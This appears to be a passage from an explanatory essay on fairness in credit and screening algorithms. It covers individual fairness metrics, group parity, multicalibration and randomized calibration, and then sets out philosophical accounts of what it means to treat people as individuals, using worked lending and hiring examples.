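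Applied to loans, this rule would give the 230 some chance of getting one. Suppose a lender has one loan to give and two applicants, with risks of 5% and 42.5%. If merit means actually repaying, and a coin toss settles ties, the safer applicant has more merit with a probability of 69%, so the riskier one should get the loan 31% of the time. On the district's figures, the lender would then lose about 7% of the loan's value on average, whereas it would gain 5% if it always chose the safer applicant. But if merit means low risk on the lender's information, the safer applicant certainly has more merit and should always get the loan.

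Singh and colleagues also allow partial fairness, in which people get only a fraction of the chance the rule would give them. Even if applicants got half that chance, the lender would make a small loss. Singh and colleagues had better results with a system that recommended papers to people at a 2020 computer science conference. Half the users got fairer rankings, with little loss of usefulness. But a poor recommendation wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, while one default costs this lender as much as it earns from nine repayments.

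### Who decides how similar two people are

The Lipschitz condition has no content until someone supplies a similarity metric, and Fleisher argues that supplying one requires already knowing what is fair. One university might use a model that prefers white applicants. Its predictions are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. Another university might add points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because they tend to have less access to test preparation, so that a Black applicant with 1250 points counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university treats similar people similarly under some metric. We need a moral judgement about these uses of race to distinguish the two cases, and the condition doesn't provide one.

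Dwork and colleagues might accept much of this. They say that the metric will usually be society's best current approximation to the truth, and they want it open to public debate. On that view, people must state their moral judgements openly to meet the condition, and then apply them to everyone. Fleisher agrees that the condition may be useful in this way, but denies that it defines fairness or should replace other tests. In lending, default risk is a less neutral metric than it looks, because it counts two borrowers as different even if one is riskier only because employers discriminate against her.

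Several researchers have tried to learn the metric from human judgements. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) uses questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", which are presumably easier to answer than requests to rate similarity as a number. Fleisher objects to such methods because asking more people removes random errors but not biases that most of them share.

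Another option is to use the data to define similarity, so that two people are similar if they share the traits that best predict default. Eva objects that the algorithm that picks these traits would also need to be fair, and checking this with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Equally accurate algorithms may also pick different traits. The reconciliation procedure of Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein doesn't help with the first problem, but it partly addresses the second if distance is the difference in predicted risk, because widespread disagreement about risk shows that at least one model is wrong.

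The choice of features matters as much as the choice of metric. Räz considers records so detailed that no two people share them, for example because they include fingerprints. If any difference puts two people at a distance of 1, every scoring meets the condition, including one that singles out a particular person for refusal. If the records contain only postal codes, as we saw, the condition requires everyone in a district to get the same score. This is a form of the reference class problem, since the features determine who counts as the same. A sensible metric would ignore fingerprints because they have nothing to do with repaying loans, but then people's protection comes from the judgement about which features are relevant, and the formula only applies that judgement.

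Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, report that deployed systems still use individual fairness less often than group measures, mainly because suitable metrics are hard to specify. Group measures need only a model's outputs, people's group membership and sometimes the outcomes. Newer methods for individual fairness learn a measure of similarity or test whether a person's prediction would change if only their group membership changed. A model that gave everyone a score of 20% would also pass the second kind of test, because its predictions never change.

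### Similar treatment and equal rates for groups

Treating similar people similarly can conflict with approving equal shares of each group. Let p be the chance of approval for applicants with a 5% risk and q the chance for those with a 42.5% risk. If distance depends only on risk, p and q must be the same in both districts. Equal approval rates then require

0.60p + 0.40q = 0.92p + 0.08q,

which is true only if p = q. The lender would have to give all 2,000 applicants the same chance.

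Dwork and colleagues reach a similar result with loan advertisements, in an example where almost all members of a minority have low credit scores. But they warn that without parity, a hostile lender could show people with low scores an advertisement designed to put them off, and so drive away nearly all its minority customers while keeping most of the others. As a compromise, they require parity between the groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group, and they treat similar people from different groups as similarly as those requirements allow.

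They also prove that, under the Lipschitz condition, the largest possible gap between two groups' approval rates equals the "earthmover distance" if no distance exceeds 1. This is the smallest average distance we would have to move the members of one group to make it match the other. If the two risk levels are at a distance of 1, we would have to move 32% of one district's applicants from one level to the other, so the gap can reach 32 percentage points. It reaches that limit with the finer score, where the approval rates are 92% and 60%.

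Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study the conflict for rules that achieve parity with the least loss of accuracy. They consider adjustments to finished predictions and leave out lotteries. Under mild assumptions, they prove that such a rule can't satisfy the Lipschitz condition unless the original predictions already had parity. The best adjustment depends on a person's group, so two equally qualified people from different groups get different results. A looser condition, which lets the predictions for similar people differ by up to a fixed amount, can be compatible with parity. Benítez-Peña and colleagues review many methods of seeking a compromise by changing the training data, the learning procedure or the finished predictions.

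Eva thinks the principle behind the Lipschitz condition works better for groups. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. We can measure how similar two groups are from their default rates, without judges or a second algorithm. The two districts' base rates differ by 12 percentage points. The finer score passes because its averages are 20% and 8%, while a score of 14% for everyone fails because the districts' averages are the same.

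But scoring everyone at their district's base rate also satisfies base rate tracking, as does any other score calibrated within groups. Eva concedes that base rate tracking can't detect a lender who swaps the scores of a good and a bad applicant from the same group, and suggests combining it with other group measures. Unequal false positive rates would reveal a problem in these two districts, but not in two districts with the same base rate.

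Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict comes from unstated assumptions rather than rival principles. Suppose applicants to a college from group A have lower test scores than those from group B. If the admissions panel blames obstacles outside the applicants' control, it can require equal admission rates, or it can just as well change the similarity metric so that 1500 points in group A count as equal to 1600 in group B. If it attributes the difference to free choices, it has little reason to do either. The panel has to decide whether the applicants are responsible for the difference, and it can express its answer through either a group or an individual fairness measure.

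This is convincing where the adjustment corrects a test that understates people's ability, but less so where the risk itself differs. To raise the original district's approval rate from 60% to 92%, the lender would have to count 320 of the riskier applicants as similar to the safer ones. About 136 would still default, and the lender would lose the value of 104 loans across the 320. Binns recognises that some people really are less likely to succeed, for reasons that aren't their fault, and thinks it can be unjust to hold this against them. That may be right, but even with a new metric, someone would still have to decide who should pay for the defaults.

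Binns also doubts that individual fairness is fundamentally about individuals, because a model that meets the condition still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Räz disagrees, since a metric with enough features can tell everyone apart. But such a metric may put no limit on how the lender treats any of them.

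## Calibrating scores for smaller and smaller groups

A score of 20% for everyone in the district is calibrated and satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but checking only the 600 safer applicants shows that it is too high for them, because 5% of them default. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues built multicalibration on this kind of check, requiring scores to be calibrated on many overlapping groups.

They describe how a lender could come to rely on a group average without any hostility. In their example, the members of a community are poor and, on average, unlikely to repay a mortgage. A lender that cares only about returns can gain more by telling applicants apart elsewhere, so it puts its effort there and gives everyone in the community the same low estimate. It then refuses the members who would have repaid, so it collects few records that could help identify them.

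### The definition

Let pᵢ be the probability that person i has the outcome, given all the information the lender has, and let xᵢ be the person's score. The score is calibrated on a group S with tolerance α if, for every value v,

|average of (xᵢ − pᵢ) over the members of S with score v| ≤ α.

The lender may leave out up to a share α of the group, because too few people may receive some scores for it to measure them. A score is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups C if it meets this condition on every group in C. Each group must contain at least a share γ of the population.

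Suppose C includes the 600 safer applicants and the tolerance is four percentage points. The scores of all but 24 of them (4% of 600) must then lie between 1% and 9%, so a lender with a 10% threshold will approve at least 576. With a tolerance of 15 points, the score of 20% would pass again.

### Correcting the scores step by step

The algorithm repeatedly takes a group and a score, finds the members of the group who have that score, and compares the score with their actual default rate. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, it shifts those members' scores by the difference. It stops when no group in the collection has such a gap at any score.

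In the district, we can start everyone at 20%. (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start everyone at 50%, which would only add a step here.)

| People tested | Score | Default rate | Correction | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 600 | 20% | 5% | −0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135 |
| Everyone in the district still at 20% | 20% | 42.5% | +0.225 | 0.4 × 0.225² = 0.0203 |

The lender can turn the group-average score into the finer score with two corrections, without listing the 400 riskier applicants as a group. Once the first correction moves the other 600 to 5%, only the 400 are left at 20%, so testing everyone in the district with that score shows that it is too low.

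The same thing happens with Emily, the white, 20-year-old woman with a score of 80%. Suppose the collection contains only men, women, Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. The algorithm first lowers the women's scores to 67.5%. The white people with a score of 67.5% are now all women, and the algorithm lowers their scores to 65%. The 20-year-olds with a score of 65% are now all white women, and it raises their scores to 70%, the actual rate for white women of 20. Later corrections may change Emily's score again, but if the tolerance is small enough, the algorithm can stop only when her score is close to 70%.

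The algorithm must eventually stop because each correction lowers an error that can't fall below zero, as in the procedure for reconciling two models. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of corrections grows at most in proportion to 1/(α⁴γ).

A real lender has to estimate default rates from past loans. Because each test depends on the results of earlier ones, an algorithm that reuses the same records may fit patterns that arose by chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a little noise to the test results, a technique from research on publishing statistics without revealing anyone's personal data.

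### Data, computing time and accuracy

A multicalibrated score exists for any collection of large enough groups, and its formula need not be much more complicated than the rules that define the groups. This follows from the algorithm, which builds the score from a starting value and a list of corrections.

Learning the score from past cases takes a number of records proportional to

log|C| / (α^(11/2) × γ^(3/2)),

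where |C| is the number of groups. Suppose a lender records 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant and wants calibration on every group that four of them can define, such as employed homeowners under 30 with no late payments. There are 438,480 such combinations, but the logarithm of that number is only 13. The tolerance costs much more. With α at 0.04 and γ at 0.4, the formula gives about 2.5 billion records, leaving constants aside. This is a worst case: with 600 past loans to people like the 600, a lender could already estimate their 5% default rate to within about a percentage point.

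Later theory has greatly reduced the number of records required. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, reports that for a limited list of groups, about 1/ε³ records are both necessary and sufficient, where ε is an error averaged over the whole population. A group with 40% of the population and scores that are four percentage points off adds 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 to this error. At an error of 0.016, the best known method needs roughly 300,000 records for the lender's 438,480 groups. The guarantee is somewhat weaker because it averages over scores. It also protects small groups poorly, since an overall error of 0.016 allows any scores at all for a group with 1% of the population.

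The original algorithm's computing time is proportional to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding a general shortcut is as hard as a well-known problem in learning theory, which researchers believe has no fast solution in general. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of groups. Okoroafor's algorithm uses a search routine that finds a badly scored group without checking every group, but for rich collections of groups this needs more data than an exhaustive search.

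Okoroafor also proves that for some collections, measuring how far someone else's score is from multicalibration is harder than producing a multicalibrated score. This is a problem for a regulator who has to check a lender's claims. The regulator might do better to demand a stricter version of the requirement, which lets the checker pick a different group at each score and is easier to check.

Multicalibration doesn't have to make a score less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is less than 6α above that of the best in the set, where α is the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.04 allows an extra error of 0.24, about seven times the error of giving everyone in the district the group average, so the bound is not very reassuring. The proof is more reassuring because it shows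 that where multicalibration changes a predictor a lot, the change is an improvement. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) adds that multicalibration on a rich collection of groups, unlike calibration alone, guarantees low prediction error.

### The people it leaves out

Multicalibration helps the 570 because income and credit history identify the group of 600 they belong to. It does nothing for the 230, whose score of 42.5% is already right given the lender's information. At 23% of the district, they are a large enough group for multicalibration to cover, but no recorded fact identifies them.

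Calibration on every subgroup, measured against what people actually do, would protect them too, but Hu pointed out that only a perfect predictor could achieve it. It would have to give a score of zero to the 230 who don't default and a score of one to the 170 who do.

The protection also depends on the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that it may mean little if the lender has made few loans in a community, or knows nothing about its members except that they belong to it. They also take the outcomes as given, even where past discrimination has lowered people's earnings. Hu's objection implies that a longer list of groups still doesn't settle which group's rate is a person's own.

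Some people can also lose access to loans when scores become more accurate. In the neighbouring district, a lender that replaced the group average with a multicalibrated score would start refusing the 80 riskier applicants, including the 46 who would have repaid.

### How close ordinary training comes

Every correction lowers the model's prediction error, and ordinary training also works by lowering error, so a flexible model with enough data might be nearly multicalibrated without the corrections. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) studies when this happens. It doesn't happen for every type of model, because in a limited family of models, one that isn't multicalibrated may have lower error than one that is, and training will select the model with lower error.

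*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Five of the datasets were tables of facts about people, like those lenders use, and the researchers ran correction algorithms on these over 40,000 times. The corrections usually made little difference for model types that tend to be well calibrated even without correction, such as simple neural networks and logistic regression. For these models, the corrections improved calibration for the worst-scored group by at most one percentage point when predicting credit-card defaults, and by three to seven points when predicting which American mortgage applications lenders accept.

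The corrections also use up data, because the lender must hold back some records from training. On the mortgage data, a neural network was best calibrated for its worst-scored group when Hansen and colleagues held back 40% of the training records, but most accurate when they held back 10%. The difference in accuracy was about 2%. Simple recalibration of the whole population's scores often worked nearly as well as the special algorithms. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites such results and asks whether new methods could work with fewer records.

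Scores can still be wrong for some groups even when correction barely improves them. On a set of medical records, the neural network's error for its worst-scored group was nearly nine points, and the best correction reduced it only to about eight. The groups were also mostly demographic, such as married people over 60. A lender's scores could be well calibrated for all of these groups even if the lender ignored an income record that would identify its safest applicants.

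Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) viewed special corrections more favourably in *MCGrad*. They work mostly at Meta, where they found that many engineers struggled to say which groups mattered. Their method needs only a list of features. It trains small decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where the model is wrong, corrects the scores, and repeats until the error on held-back records stops falling. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 models, it beat a standard recalibration on 24.

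MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of logistic regression by 56% on average across 11 public datasets, compared with about 10% for a common simple recalibration and 1% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. On the credit-card data, MCGrad reduced the error by only 4%, so for loans the study roughly agrees with Hansen's, although Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict Hansen's. Tax and colleagues measure how strong the statistical evidence of an error is, so the same gap in default rates produces a larger measured error in a larger dataset. Their largest reduction, 93%, was on a dataset of 3.2 million people, whereas the credit-card data cover 30,000.

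So ordinary training seems to produce nearly calibrated scores on some credit data, at least for broad groups and for models that use all the recorded facts. It probably does less well where lenders lack good records of outcomes. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports experiments on credit-default and mortgage data, among others, in which models learned without clean outcome labels. These models were less well calibrated before correction, and corrections based on the same imperfect information were especially useful.

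### A random score for each person

Researchers have defined dozens of kinds of calibration. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, sort them into three types and show that, under suitable conditions, the three types coincide for yes-or-no outcomes such as default. More kinds of calibration are possible when the outcome is a number, such as a measure of creditworthiness. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, use one of these to offer calibration for each individual, which sounds like what the 230 lack.

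The lender's forecast here assigns a probability to each part of a range of possible values. Individual calibration requires the forecast to be right at every percentile for every person. For example, each applicant's true value must have a 20% chance of falling below the forecast's 20th percentile. Zhao and colleagues prove that no test on a finite set of records can confirm individual calibration for a fixed forecast, essentially because the records contain at most one outcome for each person.

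They therefore let the forecast vary at random. The lender draws a number r between 0 and 1 and tries to issue a forecast that puts the applicant's true value at percentile r. Suppose the true value is 70 and the forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. The forecast centres on about 78 if r is 0.2 and about 62 if r is 0.8. The lender doesn't know that the value is 70, so it trains a neural network to produce such forecasts, using past cases with known outcomes.

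The guarantee means that if the applicant could apply many times, the method would place her too low about as often as too high. It doesn't ensure that today's score is right. A lender that requires a forecast centred above 65 would approve her on the first draw and refuse her on the second, even though nothing about her had changed. The lender can't avoid this by averaging several draws, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, averaging destroys the guarantee.

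A forecast can also meet the standard while ignoring the applicant. The lender could draw r and give everyone the same forecast, with probability r of a value far below any realistic one and probability 1 − r of a value far above. Each person's true value would then sit at percentile r of the forecast. This is even less informative than the group average, so Zhao and colleagues also train the network to make precise forecasts. In their experiment on neighbourhood crime rates, putting more emphasis on individual calibration made forecasts better calibrated for the worst-scored groups but less precise. The method works best when the recorded facts nearly determine the outcome and the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. It would do little for the 230 if their repayment depends on events that haven't happened yet.

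Random forecasts most clearly benefit the bank in Zhao and colleagues' simulation, where customers know when the bank overrates them and apply only then. Random forecasts leave these customers no consistent error to exploit, so the bank does better than it would with ordinary forecasts. When customers apply at random, the bank does worse with random forecasts than with ordinary ones. Recent work on multicalibration has moved away from random scores. A 2026 method that needed very little data produced them, but later algorithms that year, including Okoroafor's, can give the same person the same score every time.

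### Better candidates ranked below worse ones

A calibrated score can also put people from the same group in the wrong order. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, study tools that shortlist job candidates by their probability of being qualified, so high scores are good. With ten candidates at each of two scores, one of their examples works out like this:

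| | Score of 0.7 (rejected) | Score of 0.8 (shortlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 of 8 qualified | 1 of 2 qualified |
| Men | 2 of 2 qualified | 7 of 8 qualified |
| All | 7 of 10 qualified | 8 of 10 qualified |

The tool is perfectly calibrated over all candidates, and the shortlisted candidates are more likely to be qualified than the rejected ones. Yet the rejected women are more likely to be qualified than the shortlisted women, and the same is true of the men. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, is possible because most of the shortlisted candidates are men, who are more often qualified in this example.

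Okati and colleagues require that, within each group, people with higher scores be at least as likely to be qualified as people with lower ones. Calibration within groups would ensure this, but they consider it stricter than necessary. Their correction merges neighbouring scores until every group meets this requirement, and they give an efficient algorithm that keeps as many distinct scores as possible.

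In the example, the algorithm has to merge the only two scores, so all 20 candidates get 0.75. This removes the reversal by removing the ranking, so the employer must shortlist everybody or draw lots. Multicalibration on men and women would instead split the scores by sex, but the tool would have to use each candidate's sex. Merging needs that information only to estimate the rates beforehand. Merging can't help the 570, because everyone has the same score of 20% and there is no order to reverse.

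To see how often reversals occur, Okati and colleagues used American census data on 3.2 million people, with employment as a proxy for being qualified. With 15 distinct scores, more than 30% of non-citizens had a score at which people in their group were more likely to be employed than at some higher score. For people born in the United States, the figure was close to zero. Some reversals may be noise, because the smallest citizenship group has only about 33 people per score in the data used to estimate the rates.

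Finer scores raised the share of people at risk of a reversal from below 5% with ten or fewer distinct scores to above 12% with 40. After the correction, employers needed only slightly longer shortlists to find five qualified people. Okati and colleagues see this as shifting the burden of a poor screening tool from the applicants to the employer, who has to interview a few more of them.

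## The claim to be treated as an individual

A borrower who is denied a loan because of her postal code will probably complain that the lender should have judged her as an individual, not that its scores weren't multicalibrated. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch describes a similar complaint about promotions. If women of a certain age leave promising careers for family reasons more often than men do, employers may hesitate to promote them. A woman who has never considered leaving might tell such an employer, "Don't judge me by my group!"

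As an argument, the complaint has three steps:

1. People have a claim to be treated as individuals.
2. Someone who applies a group's rate to one of its members does not treat that person as an individual.
3. So applying the rate wrongs that person.

Many people accept the first step. The philosopher Lawrence Blum, for example, has written that failing to see people as individuals is a moral fault and part of what is bad about all stereotyping. The second step depends on what treating someone as an individual involves. The most natural account implies that almost every decision anyone makes about other people is wrong.

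### Why a person's own record is also a group statistic

Suppose the lender ignores postal codes and looks only at whether a borrower has paid her past debts. Her record helps predict her next payment only if people with similar records usually keep paying, and the lender learns that from other borrowers. The lender still applies a group's rate to her, but the group is now people who have never missed a payment. Even with the finer score, the lender bases its refusal of the 230 applicants who would have repaid on how often other people with similar incomes and credit histories default.

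Aigner and Cain made the same point about test results. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer applies it to rules and decisions in general. He disputes the belief, which many people hold, that it is wrong to rely on a statistically sound generalisation if it has exceptions, and writes that this belief "may not even be plausible". Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) reports Schauer's comparison with insurers, whose work depends on generalising. Most people accept this when they buy car insurance.

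*Generalizing Disability*, a review of the book, discusses a similar, older view. The legal scholars Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek worried especially about rules that cover too many people, because they reach "the innocent bystander". But they objected to categories only when the evidence didn't support them or the law forbade them. The 570 reliable applicants are innocent bystanders when the lender refuses the whole district, yet the district's 20% default rate is sound evidence.

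Blum (2002), in *Racial Discrimination and Color Blindness*, also rejects the second step, at least where someone is choosing among applicants. A college that selects people by grades, test scores and recommendations is using a collection of group characteristics, whether or not it also considers race. Blum considers the distinction between grades, which applicants work for, and race, which they are born into, to be different from the one between individuals and groups. For most people, sex, race and place of origin matter at least as much to their sense of who they are as anything they have achieved. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, adds that nobody would complain if a singing group excluded everyone who is tone-deaf.

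Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, calls this the problem of absurdity. A five-year-old loses her mother in a supermarket, sees someone in a uniform and expects that person to help because shop assistants do. She has judged a stranger by group membership, but it is hard to believe she has done anything wrong.

One could reply that individual treatment is a matter of degree. A law that requires a safety test for every dog treats dogs more individually than a ban on certain breeds does. Eidelson uses this example in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* to identify a "thin" sense of individual treatment, which means using narrower reference classes and more information. Even the testing law generalises, since it applies to all dogs and no cats. In the thin sense, the finer score treats the district's applicants more individually than the group-average score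 does. More individualised decisions are often more accurate, which is a good reason to prefer them, but this is also true of decisions about dogs. Someone who thinks the lender owes applicants a special kind of respect therefore needs a further argument.

### Using all the relevant information

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a definition in 2011 that avoids the absurdity. As Beeghly and others quote it, one person treats another as an individual if and only if all the relevant information that is reasonably available informs the treatment. That information may be statistical. The lost child meets this definition because the uniform is the only information she has. A lender fails to meet it if it uses the district's base rate and ignores the credit histories in its files.

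This supports the complaint of the 570 but not that of the 230. If the lender uses the finer score, it has treated the 230 as individuals by this definition, and it still refuses them.

The definition doesn't specify which costs and losses determine whether information is reasonably available. The finer score earns the lender 30 loan values from 1,000 applicants, or 3% of a loan's value per applicant. If checking someone's income and credit history costs more than that, the lender does better to refuse everyone without checking. One could then say that the information isn't reasonably available, so even the group-average score treats people as individuals. But if one counts what the 570 lose by being refused, the lender may have to pay for the information.

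As we saw, a bank can predict default from the people a client sends money to. On this view, if that information is relevant and the bank already has it, treating a careful borrower as an individual requires the bank to consider the default of a brother she sends money to. Most people who demand individual treatment presumably want the bank to ignore such information.

Beeghly objects that the definition excuses some prejudice. A man on a bus passes people protesting for gay rights and silently thinks of them as degenerates. He grew up in a closed sect that kept other views from him, and he can't get off the bus to talk to anyone. The more sheltered he is, the less information is reasonably available to him, and the stronger the case that, by the definition, he treats the protesters as individuals.

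Beeghly also points out that someone who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat the cup as an individual, but does nothing wrong. If the same failure is wrong when it concerns a person, the reason must lie in something we owe to people, which the definition leaves out. Eidelson similarly objects that Lippert-Rasmussen has described a general duty to be careful with evidence, and Munch and Knudsen endorse this objection in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. The criticism is fair if the definition is meant to explain what is wrong with the failure, but Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't claim that it does. He thinks that failing to treat someone as an individual is not wrong in itself.

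### Giving weight to people's choices

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, tries to identify what we owe specifically to people. He argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they can shape their own lives. Treating someone as an individual means respecting this capacity in two ways. We should give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how the person has used it. We should also avoid judging what they will choose in a way that belittles their ability to choose.

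Beeghly illustrates the second part with a woman at a party. Someone who expects her to pick up a baby because women's biology compels them to love babies denies that she has a choice, while someone who merely thinks that women are likely to do so leaves the choice to her. Similarly, a lender can estimate an applicant's risk of default at 20% without supposing that people from her district are incapable of paying their debts.

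Eidelson's account explains why a repayment record seems much fairer than a postal code, even though both are group statistics. A borrower's ten years of on-time payments are evidence of what she has made of her life. Alice, who never missed a payment, can complain that the electricity company ignored this evidence and looked at her car and date of birth instead. But Eidelson insists that respect never requires anyone to leave out true and relevant facts. The company may still consider Alice's postal code, as long as it also gives her record proper weight.

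Income is harder to classify because people choose their incomes only within limits. The lender needs both income and credit history to recognise the district's 600 safer applicants. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition treats all relevant facts alike, whereas Eidelson's gives priority to facts that reflect choices. On Eidelson's account, an applicant who can be recognised as safe only by her income therefore has a weaker complaint, even though the lender's mistake about her is just as large.

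The account also seems to allow harsh conclusions about people with bad records. Suppose a borrower defaulted on two loans at 20 and has had no debts since. Her defaults are evidence of how she used her autonomy, so a lender that rejects her because of them is taking her choices seriously. The lender can admit that she may have changed and still say that 40% of people with her record default. Eidelson would object if the lender gave the old defaults unreasonable weight or overlooked signs that she had changed. If there are no such signs, she is in the same position as the 230. David Wasserman, who defended a similar view earlier, thought that judging people by group could ignore their ability to act differently from their own past as well as from their associates. His view would help the borrower, but it would also make credit histories suspect, which were supposed to be the respectful alternative.

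Munch and Knudsen argue that Eidelson confuses disregarding someone's autonomy with failing to treat them as an individual. Someone who wrongfully locks you in a room disregards your autonomy, but you would hardly say they had failed to see you as an individual. Munch and Knudsen propose that treating people as individuals means recognising them as agents, whose own beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do. On this view, a statistic is acceptable if it tracks those causes. A father who grabs the first person in a white coat in an emergency room relies on a stereotype, but a sensible one, since being a doctor leads people both to wear white coats and to help sick children. An admissions officer who rejects an applicant named Muhammad, because crime is more common in the racial group that the name suggests, can't give this kind of explanation, since belonging to a racial group doesn't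 by itself account for how anyone will act.

This works well for the white coat but less well for loans. Many people default because they lose a job or fall ill, which has little to do with their intentions. A low income predicts default partly because it leaves people without savings to get through such a setback. On Munch and Knudsen's view, such a statistic doesn't obviously track the borrower's agency, so a lender that considers income may be failing to treat her as an individual. Yet few people would think a lender insults applicants by asking what they earn.

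Beeghly's man on the bus is a problem for Eidelson's account too. The man has no access to the protesters' life stories, and he may believe they chose freely and chose badly. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals can be part of what is wrong with a stereotype, but only sometimes, and only because of a more basic wrong such as disrespect.

### Whether the wrong depends on the group

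If generalising is not wrong in itself, the objection may be to generalising from certain traits. Anti-discrimination laws list some of these, such as race, religion and sex, but Hinsch points out that the lists don't explain what is wrong with using those traits. Using them is sometimes acceptable, as when a film director insists on a black actor to play Martin Luther King, or a city prefers social workers from the ethnic group they will serve. Shin notes that American law also permits many irrelevant classifications. An employer who acts on an irrational dislike of people from St. Louis probably breaks no federal law against discrimination. Shin thinks the law singles out race and similar traits because they mark lasting and unjust inequalities. If so, even the legal right to individual treatment depends on a concern for groups.

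Another possibility is that it is unfair to judge people by traits they did not choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can change their religion or marital status, but refusing someone on those grounds still seems to be discrimination. Blum compares two employers who both reject applicants for something they can't change. Yvonne hires only people with a particular golden skin tone, and her staff include people of every race. Amy is prejudiced against black people and won't hire them. Most of us would think Amy's policy is worse.

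On Blum's account, Amy's policy adds to a stigma that black people already face throughout society and helps keep them in a subordinate position. An employer or taxi driver can contribute to this pattern without prejudice. Some drivers, for example, pass by black customers because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the risk of robbery is higher. One difficulty for such views, raised in the encyclopedia, is that one driver's decision makes almost no difference to the overall pattern. Eidelson offers a different reason why racial inferences can wrong people who suffer no other harm. Social conventions give some acts, such as raising a middle finger, an insulting meaning, and drawing inferences from someone's race may be one of those acts.

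Deborah Hellman focuses on where the trait's predictive value comes from. She argues that we have a duty not to compound injustice by treating the effects of an earlier wrong as a reason to make its victim worse off. One of her examples is insurers that refused to cover women whose partners had beaten them, because these women were more likely to make claims. The insurers' statistics may have been right, but refusing coverage further harmed the women because of their partners' violence.

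Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* gives a hiring example of what avoiding this can involve. In it, 500 men and 500 women apply for the same position. Past discrimination has kept most of the women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 men are qualified but only 20 women. A committee that ignores sex correctly assesses 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

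| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Committee judges qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Of these, really qualified | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |

The committee's judgements are not calibrated within groups, since when it judges someone qualified, it is right much more often about men than about women. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no unfair bias in this and concludes that fairness doesn't require calibration.

Now suppose the committee learns these rates and hires only people who are more likely than not to be qualified. If it takes sex into account, it will reject all 66 women, including the 18 it has correctly judged qualified. If it ignores sex, everyone it has judged qualified has a 69% chance of being so, and it can hire them all. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of individual treatment favours taking sex into account, because an applicant's sex is relevant here and easy to find out. If the women have a complaint,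 it must rest on something else, plausibly Hellman's duty, because the committee would be turning the earlier discrimination into a reason for rejecting them.

Hellman's duty applies to almost everything a lender might use to predict default, because injustice affects people's incomes, savings and schooling. It is best understood as one reason among others, which a lender could outweigh by showing how much it would lose. The duty also supports a different complaint from the one at the start of this section. If discrimination by employers has made a borrower poor, refusing her for being poor compounds the injustice whether or not she would repay. The 170 who default might therefore have this complaint as much as the 230 who repay, while a reliable payer who has suffered no injustice does not have it.

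Hinsch proposes a more general test, under which discrimination is a social practice, guided by rules, that imposes unreasonable burdens on people. The test doesn't depend on lists of traits or on history. Statistically sound profiles can fail it, and Hinsch treats the fairness of profiling procedures as a matter of degree. The test allows objections to profiles that use unlisted traits, but to apply it we need to know how heavy a burden is reasonable for people who are exceptions to the profile.

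### Postal codes, young drivers, smokers and exam grades

If Schauer and Blum are right, none of the following four practices is wrong merely because it generalises. How the other accounts disagree about these practices depends on the details.

| | Does it use all available information? | Does it give weight to choices? | Does it avoid compounding injustice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing loans to a postal code | No, if payment records are easy to get | No, on the same condition | Depends on why residents pay late |
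| Charging young drivers more | Yes, for new drivers | Yes, for new drivers | Yes |
| Rejecting applicants who smoke | Only if it also considers their work records | Only if it also considers their work records | Usually |
| England's 2020 exam grades | No, for many pupils | No | Probably not |

In the postal-code example, the punctual 20% have a complaint on both Lippert-Rasmussen's and Eidelson's accounts if the company could look up who pays on time. If it couldn't, they have none on either account. They might still have one on Munch and Knudsen's, because living somewhere doesn't explain how a person will act. On Hellman's account, if residents pay late because banks once refused to lend there, or because employers discriminate against them, refusing them compounds the injustice.

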